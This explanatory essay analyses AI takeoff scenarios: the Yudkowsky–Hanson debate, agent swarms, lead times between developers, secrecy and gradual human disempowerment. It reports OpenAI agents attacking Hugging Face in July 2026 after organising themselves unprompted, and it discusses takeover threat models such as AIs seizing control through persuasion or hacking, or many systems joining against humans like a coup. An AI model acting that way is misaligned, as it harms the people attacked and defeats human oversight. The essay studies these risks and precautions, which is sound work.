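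Hanson replied that this theory fitted the past badly. It implied that writing and science should have caused the great accelerations, but few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. He also said that being able to change yourself doesn't give you the wisdom to do it well. The second reply has held up well so far. AI systems can now edit the code used to train their successors, but developers still have to run expensive experiments to find out which edits help.

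Yudkowsky answered the premises about knowledge and trade by arguing that AI parts would be hard to exchange, so a project's gains would stay inside the project. The review quotes his example of two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds other ideas on it, so their thoughts end up "effectively written in a different language". This could happen even if the same programmers had built both. He thought improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to pass on, because it is easier for an AI to modify its own code than to sell the modification to an AI built differently.

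### How their predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, scores the debaters' predictions that events had tested by then. It awards each one to the debater whose followers would have been less surprised by the outcome.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Review's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky |
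| Which comes first, AI or a brain copied into a computer? | Probably the copied brain | Probably AI | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Hanson |
| Do advances in one project help others? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Computing power and knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |

It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though it accepts that the result could also be read as a tie or a clear win for him. He did best on sharing, since nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, most use the same basic design, and developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can even average the internal numbers of two related networks and get a network that sensibly blends the two.

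That kind of averaging works when the networks have the same design and training data, which is most often true inside a single company. Advances also spread only if someone reveals them. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence on what was speeding up its research, partly because other developers could have used it. Hanson was right that AI advances would be technically easy to transfer, but companies may be less willing to share them as the advances become more valuable.

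Yudkowsky's worst result was on computing power. He guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be enough to run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. But AI progress since 2012 has depended on using more and more computing power. Later figures, however, make this question more evenly balanced than the review suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year better hardware multiplies the available computing power by 1.5, higher spending multiplies it by 2.5, and better algorithms multiply what developers can do with it by 3.

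Since these factors multiply, we can compare them by their logarithms. Hardware and spending together give a factor of 3.75, so algorithms account for about 45% of the growth. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate, that algorithms multiply effective computing power by 6 a year, which would raise their share to 58%. Yudkowsky was wrong that computing power would hardly matter, but algorithms may have mattered just as much. But most of the improvement in algorithms came from many small changes, as Hanson would have expected.

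Large general models are harder to count as evidence for either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson expected progress to come from combining many small contributions, and he thought serious AI projects might import Cyc's hand-made knowledge. Instead, companies train one network on enormous amounts of text, and that network can write software, translate and prove theorems. This counts in favour of Yudkowsky, who thought a good general design would matter more than a store of hand-coded facts. But the network gets its abilities from text that millions of people wrote, so Hanson was right that AI would need a vast amount of accumulated knowledge. Several companies have also built models of similar ability using huge data centres, whereas Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement with a brilliant design.

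The score therefore depends on how much weight one gives to generality, sharing and computing power. All the predictions concern AI that couldn't yet do most of its own research, while Yudkowsky's central claim is about what happens once it can, so Hanson's narrow win is only indirect evidence about that later period. But it weakens the case for a local crossing, because one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one was that sharing would be difficult.

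### Services and patchworks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different kind of decentralised crossing in 2019, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. In his view, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to its own task, than from a single agent (as summarised in *Distributional AGI Safety* by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). One service might design circuits, another test software and another draft contracts. Together they could outperform people at nearly everything, although none would have plans beyond its own task.

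Such a collection of services could also speed up AI research. Services that write and test software can help build new services, so AI can improve AI without one system rewriting itself. Yudkowsky's point about improving every part at once would then apply to the whole industry instead of a single machine.

The main objection to the decentralised view is the rise of general models since 2019. A company that wants translation, programming and legal summaries can now get all three from one model. What may look like a market with many services relies mostly on models from a few firms. An agent that can plan across tasks is also useful to customers, so developers have a reason to build one even if a set of limited services would be safer.

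Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to the lower gap, between current AI and human level. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first delegates tasks to the others and combines their results. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes code to analyse the trends.

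They expect a patchwork mostly for economic reasons. The best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. The network also needs common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, that let agents find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and its abilities will grow slowly.

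A patchwork could still arrive suddenly. If someone introduced a much better orchestrator (software that divides up tasks and sends each part to the right agent), a network of existing agents could become far more capable overnight. This might go unnoticed, because tests of single models would show no change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone.

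But single agents are improving quickly, which reduces the need for a patchwork. *Distributional AGI Safety* notes that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take people three hours, but the best models have long been able to. A single model that can search the web and run code can now do all four jobs in the example. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) state the general objection in the title of their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The argument from cost holds up better, because a company may prefer a cheap specialist even if an expensive general model could do the same work.

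### From human level to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to the upper gap. By their standard, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Coordinating many AI agents is one of four routes they describe, along with more computing power, new methods and recursive self-improvement. They expect progress on several at once.

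A research institute can solve problems that no single member could, so a large enough organisation of human-level AIs might be superintelligent even if no AI in it were more capable than a person. The agents could coordinate through a market, using prices and auctions to divide up the work. They could also have a central leader, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee without layers of managers. A centrally led collective might belong to one company, so this route doesn't always lead to a decentralised crossing.

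The collective could also improve itself through specialisation. Specialised agents do the same work with fewer resources, and the freed resources can run more agents, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with access to every scientific book. But today's specialised agents are often the same model given different instructions. Most of their gains come from working in parallel, and it is still unclear whether near-identical models can become more intelligent as a group.

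Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the economy. Evans and his coauthors expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people and eventually trillions of agents forming a society that grows like a city.

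They also cite their own research on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On hard problems, these models produce something like an argument between several people who question and correct each other. They found that encouraging this made the answers more accurate. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it does this more often.

This is evidence that a mixture of perspectives helps reasoning, but the perspectives are all inside one model, which a company could own and keep secret. The historical part of the case is also incomplete, because hominin brains grew greatly before writing or bureaucracy existed, and institutions have never been able to copy or redesign their members. Yudkowsky would say that this ability is what makes AI different.

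Groups also make mistakes that their members might avoid alone. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that people who expect a superintelligent society of agents account for collective intelligence but overlook this risk. If every agent trusts the same wrong result, adding more agents makes the group more confident without correcting the error.

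### Whether more agents means more intelligence

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations made large groups of agents, or swarms, look very powerful. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once for 88 hours, which is equivalent to roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had not worked very well. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to reach goals together.

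Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms can go from solving problems faster to solving much harder ones. He bases this on how quickly the returns to adding agents diminish. If output grows as the number of agents raised to a power, much like λ in the growth model, doubling output takes four times as many agents when the power is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many when it is 0.1.

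Models of an intelligence explosion often assume high returns to extra research labour. Naam cites one by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The data he has seen on larger groups suggest far lower returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding a small gain, no larger than the last. He admits there is much less evidence than he would like.

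He also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments follows a power law in tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. The comparison is rough because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and one good experiment can be worth a hundred poor ones.

Too many agents can even make results worse. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment in which performance peaked at a certain number of agents and then fell. Performance also fell for the larger teams of forecasting bots on Metaculus. Economists usually estimate the returns to research from its history, but Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this history may be a poor guide if AI makes the number of researchers grow extremely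 fast, because ways of dividing up the work may not keep pace.

Naam's conclusion depends partly on his view that a self-sustaining loop will probably require conceptual breakthroughs, which a swarm may not find any better than a small team. But if Hanson is right that progress comes from thousands of small insights, a swarm could look for them in parallel. OpenAI has also only recently learned to train agents to cooperate, so the returns could improve.

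Steeply diminishing returns to adding agents would weaken the case for a superintelligent swarm but support Hanson's view of competition. Suppose that one company can run ten times as many agents as its nearest rival. If research speed is proportional to the number of agents, the company does research ten times as fast and could soon be out of reach. If speed grows only as the number of agents to the power 0.1, the company is about 26% faster. Millidge (2026) argues along these lines that several AI powers are more likely than one. He thinks returns to intelligence diminish, hardware is slow to expand and leads are narrow, so rivals would probably catch up before self-improvement put anyone out of reach. They could also form a coalition against the leader. Whether the balance would last depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence.

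### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of its best model. The copies divide up research, criticise each other's results and trade tasks by auction, with no copy in charge. Evans and colleagues could fairly call this a social form of intelligence. But if the company is far ahead of everyone else, it is also a local crossing in the sense Hanson and Yudkowsky debated. The company can retrain or switch off all the copies, and their discoveries improve its next model.

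The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a real example. Understanding AI reports that hundreds of them organised themselves into teams without being told to. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* classifies swarms by how many leaders, owners' interests and AI providers they involve. It describes this one as having many leaders but a single provider, which means that a swarm without a boss can still depend entirely on one company.

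A thousand copies of one model are also less varied than a thousand people. Tomašev and colleagues think this helps the copies coordinate, because they are less likely to have conflicting aims. But the copies also share blind spots, so they might act more like one very fast researcher than a thousand different ones.

Whether the crossing is decentralised depends on who controls the copies of the AI. If the company that built it rents them to a thousand competing customers, the profits and goals are spread more widely, but the company can still keep a better version for itself. If it publishes the model so that anyone can retrain it, and firms then build on each other's versions, the crossing is decentralised even though it began with identical copies. One test is to imagine that the leading company closes tomorrow. The crossing is decentralised if several others would still reach the same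 level within a few months, and local if they would need many years, however many agents the company was running.

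## How assumptions about takeoff speed shape each position

Even if several rivals are only a few months behind the leading company, it could still cross the gap alone if AI improves fast enough in those months. Suppose a follower needs L months to reach what the leader can do now, and the capability in question doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A follower four months behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but only a sixteenth if it doubles every month.

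| Lead time | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month | Every half month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 8 months | 1.6 | 4 | 256 | 65,536 |

A follower stays within a factor of two of the leader only if it lags by no more than the doubling time. How much a given factor matters depends on what is doubling. If the length of task that AI can complete is doubling, a factor of two is the difference between a four-hour task and an eight-hour one. That lead would win a company customers but wouldn't let it take over the world. A factor of 256 is the difference between four hours and about six months of full-time work.

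### What changes the lead time

The formula treats L as fixed, which is reasonable if a follower retraces the leader's steps at the same pace and learns nothing from the leader. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to take over the world) compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one car starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car is still three seconds ahead when both reach full speed.

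The gap between leader and follower can become enormous if growth is hyperbolic. When the leader follows the curve c/(T − t) and the follower is on the same curve L months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + L/(T − t). With a four-month lead, that factor is 1.3 a year before T, 5 a month before and more than 100 on the last day. Real growth would eventually level off, and the follower would reach the same level four months later. The leader's advantage would therefore be temporary, unless the leader used those four months to stop the follower.

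In practice, the leading developer's head start, L, can change. Imitation shortens it, because copying a method is usually easier than discovering one. Theft can cut it to almost nothing overnight, although the thieves still need chips to run the stolen model and researchers to build the next one. Secrecy lengthens it. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests that developers will keep more secrets in a fast takeoff, because they will gain more by using a discovery themselves than by selling it.

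L also grows when the leader speeds up. Suppose AI doubles the leader's research speed but doesn't speed up a follower four months behind. In the next six months the leader makes progress that would take the follower a year, so the lead grows from four months to ten. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast doesn't show that a lead has grown this way, because it compares Anthropic with its own past.

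If all AI developers speed up together, lead times may shrink along with doubling times. A developer who was four months behind the leader when capability doubled every four months might be one month behind when it doubles every month. Progress is then four times as fast, but the leader is still only twice as capable as the follower. A faster takeoff therefore favours a single winner only if lead times shrink more slowly than doubling times.

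### How a slow takeoff could have one winner

A slow takeoff seems to favour many winners, because rivals have years to catch up. But Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could pull far enough ahead to take over the world. He assumed, following Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Even then, he put the chance of a single project gaining such an advantage at 30% or more.

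Kokotajlo argued from military history that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. Steamships with iron hulls had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

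Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead by using others' published work while hiding its own discoveries. Research might speed up much more than spies' ability to steal it. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

Other countries could respond by sharing their research and cutting the leader off. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. But a coalition of forty governments would spread control much more widely than one company would, even if a small group ran its laboratory.

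He later noticed a more serious problem, which was that he had confused leads measured in secret ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose the leader has 120 ideas that nobody else knows, and a follower learns 10 new ideas a month. The follower is 12 months behind. If research everywhere speeds up and the follower now learns 90 public ideas a month, the same 120 secrets give the leader a lead of only 40 days. To be 12 months ahead again, the leader would need 1,080 secrets. If it learns the same 90 public ideas and discovers 10 of its own each month, it will take eight years to reach that number.

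This correction removes much of the original argument, but it doesn't show that a faster takeoff makes a single winner less likely. A commenter asked whether the power to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." If it does, the 120 secrets are as useful as before. In the formula, L and d are both a ninth of their earlier length, so the leader's advantage is the same.

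Kokotajlo still thought a single winner was possible if one company did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. His critics thought a winner would need a majority. He also pointed out that a company wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war if it could gain control of one by lobbying. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could.

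A country could also get ahead by controlling computing power, even without secret ideas. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run will matter about as much as its labour force does today. If every country had the same models but one owned 90% of the advanced chips, that country could run nine times as many AI workers as all the others combined. Steeply diminishing returns might make the extra workers of little use in research, but they would still be useful in ordinary work. The main weakness of this scenario is that a slow takeoff gives the other countries time to build chip factories.

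### The four combinations

A crossing can be gradual or sudden, with one winner or many. The numbers in this table are invented, but each combination is possible.

| Crossing | Scenario | Lead time | Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, many winners | Firms buy each other's tools, and AI passes human experts in one profession after another over 20 years | 4 months | 12 months | 1.3 times |
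| Gradual, one winner | One government controls nearly all advanced chips and takes 20 years to reach superintelligence | 5 years | 12 months | 32 times |
| Sudden, one winner | A laboratory finds a much better method, keeps it secret and reaches superintelligence in three months | 4 months | Half a month | 256 times |
| Sudden, many winners | Five laboratories automate their research in the same month and reach superintelligence within weeks of each other | 1 week | Half a month | 1.4 times |

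People often overlook the possibility of a sudden crossing with many winners because they use "fast takeoff" to mean that one project wins. The table of main positions in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists both Yudkowsky and Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky as expecting a few systems to hold most of the power.

Several laboratories could easily cross the intelligence gap with humans at about the same time. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy similar chips, so the last missing ingredient may become available to all of them almost at once. If that ingredient is a discovery, though, one laboratory will probably make it first, and the others can keep up only if it leaks within days.

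If several laboratories crossed the gap at about the same time, they would be under great pressure not to pause. If capability doubled every half month, a laboratory that stopped for a month to test its system would fall behind by a factor of four. A project with a long lead could stop and still be ahead. Having many winners might therefore prevent one group from controlling the world but also make each group less careful.

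### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI found that between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026, 17 models topped its Capabilities Index, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98. A seven-week lead amounts to a 1.3-fold difference in capability if capability doubles every four months, but an 11-fold difference if it doubles every two weeks.

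The count makes competition between companies look closer than it was, because it includes cases where one model replaced another from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was in first place for 194 days in a row. Some changes in first place were also too small to be statistically significant.

Open-weight models provide another measure. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Several comparisons estimate how long the best of these models take to match what closed models could do:

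| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Understanding photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The Artificial Analysis figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and the furniture and cyber results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI's four-month estimate counts an open model as caught up if it was not significantly worse than the older closed model. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. The six-month lag fits the average gap of 8 points on the index, since the best models have been gaining about 15 points a year.

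The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But the outside companies that host open models for private tests may make them perform worse, which would exaggerate the difference.

A model with a good score isn't always useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it caused a sensation in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a model that people can download and one that they can use. A university without those chips could download the model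 on the day of release but might not be able to run it for years.

### Models that stay inside the company

All these measures compare released models, so they miss any that the leading developers haven't released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its staff could use an early version from 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the card on 7 April.

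If a leader holds its best model back for six months while its follower publishes immediately, a public lag of four months is really a lag of ten. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is then ahead by a factor of 5.7 instead of 2. The same delay hides more capability when progress is faster. But if two leading companies hold their models back for equally long, the delays cancel out.

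Even an announced model may be available to only a few customers. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found several such cases in the first five months of 2026, including Mythos and GPT Rosalind. It also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable, which had been widely available. A government can therefore concentrate access to AI even when several companies can build it.

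Companies may have stronger reasons for secrecy once AI can do research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would release cheaper models trained on the outputs of the best one, partly to stop rivals from copying it. Twenty interviews are a small sample, but the incentive for secrecy is obvious. If companies do keep these models internal, lead times will stop shrinking, or start growing, at about the time doubling times fall.

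### What each position needs

The claim that there is no large gap above human intelligence doesn't depend on takeoff speed, and neither does the claim that nothing can cross such a gap. If the best experts are already close to the limit, AI will stop improving soon after it reaches their level, whether that takes two years or fifty. Fast progress doesn't refute either claim, because AI could quickly reach a limit near human level, and slow progress doesn't confirm them, because even slow growth adds up to a large increase over a few centuries.

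Slow progress makes both claims seem more plausible, since a few disappointing years look much the same whether AI is near its limit or has hit a temporary obstacle. Caplan's "I'll believe it when I see it" works better as a plan if takeoff is slow. Someone who waits for proof loses little if the crossing takes 30 years, but if it takes one year, the proof may arrive too late to be useful.

People who expect a decentralised crossing must assume that advances will spread faster if progress speeds up. Hanson's view requires especially fast spread, because he thought the economy might double every month. If AI capability doubled that fast, a rival seven weeks behind would trail by a factor of three, and an open-weight developer four months behind by a factor of 16. A few large companies could remain close competitors while everyone else fell far behind. Hanson would then be right that there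 was no single winner, but the crossing would be much less decentralised than the spread of farming or industry.

His premises about trade and leaks may hold at AI's current pace but fail at a faster one. Firms need time to notice a rival's discovery, copy it and train a new model. If that takes at least two months, they can't stay within a factor of two of a leader whose capability doubles every month. Faster AI researchers could shorten the copying time, but a firm that has fallen behind will have worse AI researchers than the leader.

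A local jump can happen only if capability grows faster than advances can spread. Yudkowsky's case for such a jump could rest on a discovery that only one project has, or on automated research that helps the leader first. Leads have been short in recent years, which is some evidence against his view, but during that period capability took months to double and companies sold most of their best models.

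His argument also depends on the leader turning its advantage into control before the followers catch up. An AI that could take over through persuasion or hacking might need only days. If it first had to build factories and weapons, a four-month lead could run out before it was ready. In that case, a local jump in intelligence would produce a brief monopoly, followed by a world with several superintelligences.

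### Learning from failures or being right the first time

A slower crossing gives people more chances to learn from mistakes. Suppose it takes six months to investigate a serious failure, develop a fix and get every developer to use it. A ten-year crossing leaves time for 20 rounds of this, a one-year crossing for two, and a two-week crossing for none. In the last case, developers' safety methods would have to work on the first superintelligence after being tested only on much weaker systems.

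Continuity matters as well as speed, because lessons from a failure are more useful if the next system resembles the one that failed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could study what the agents had done and why. Those lessons would apply less if the next important system worked by a different method, as Byrnes expects.

Having more developers makes a disastrous failure more likely but may also make it easier to contain. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of a disastrous failure, the chance that at least one fails is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5% for a single developer. But when many developers have similar abilities, the others may be able to contain the one that fails, whereas nobody could contain a leader 256 times as capable.

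These positions therefore support different precautions, some of which conflict. Someone who expects a local jump will want the leading project to have excellent security and enough of a lead to stop for tests. Someone who expects a decentralised crossing will care more about common standards, and may want developers to publish their models so that no one gets too far ahead. Publishing a model helps others catch up, but it also leaves a careful leader less time for safety work. People who deny the gap will see little need for either approach, although they can still support measures against fraud, cyberattacks and other harms that don't require superintelligence.

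Governments can prepare without being certain about takeoff speed. Sarma and colleagues recommend that they plan for several scenarios, as they would for an unlikely but very destructive war, and decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Two of the suggested triggers are AI that can complete weeks-long software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic put the share of its research that Claude led in August at 26%. That figure may not measure quite the same thing as the second trigger, but a government that updated its plans only once a year could easily miss the moment when the share passed 50%.

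They also recommend much more frequent monitoring of several indicators, including how far AI has automated research inside the companies. Frequent monitoring is useful whichever view of takeoff is correct. It is a small burden if progress is slow, and if progress is fast, a yearly report might describe systems that are already several generations old.

### Losing control without a jump

People could still lose control in a gradual crossing with many winners, even though it may sound like the safest of the four. In his review, Kokotajlo said the disaster he then found most plausible was many powerful AI systems joining together against humans, which he compared to a coup. The systems might belong to dozens of rival companies, so anyone judging only by ownership would call the crossing decentralised until the systems acted together.

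*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

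Competition drives the process. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that lets AI make decisions faster, and a government that refuses to rely on AI may fall behind its neighbours. Changes in one area can also make changes in another harder to resist. For example, companies run mostly by AI could use their wealth to influence laws, while AI-written media shaped what voters thought of those laws. Competition among many developers would make this worse, because none could slow down alone without losing business.

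One objection is that people could keep control through ownership. Shareholders already live off companies they don't work for, and everyone could own a share of the AI economy. But owners depend on governments to enforce their rights, and a government that gets its taxes and its army from AI has less to fear from ignoring those rights. Governments that live off oil instead of taxes have a similar freedom, and many are less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an oil-rich exception, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

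That example suggests people could keep control if they set up the right institutions while governments and companies still need people. A slow takeoff gives them more time to do this, but it may not give them a warning as obvious as an AI system shutting down a power grid. For example, a city might let AI take over its planning decisions one at a time, with each decision cheaper and better than before. There may then be no failure to learn from until residents want something different and find they can no longer get it.
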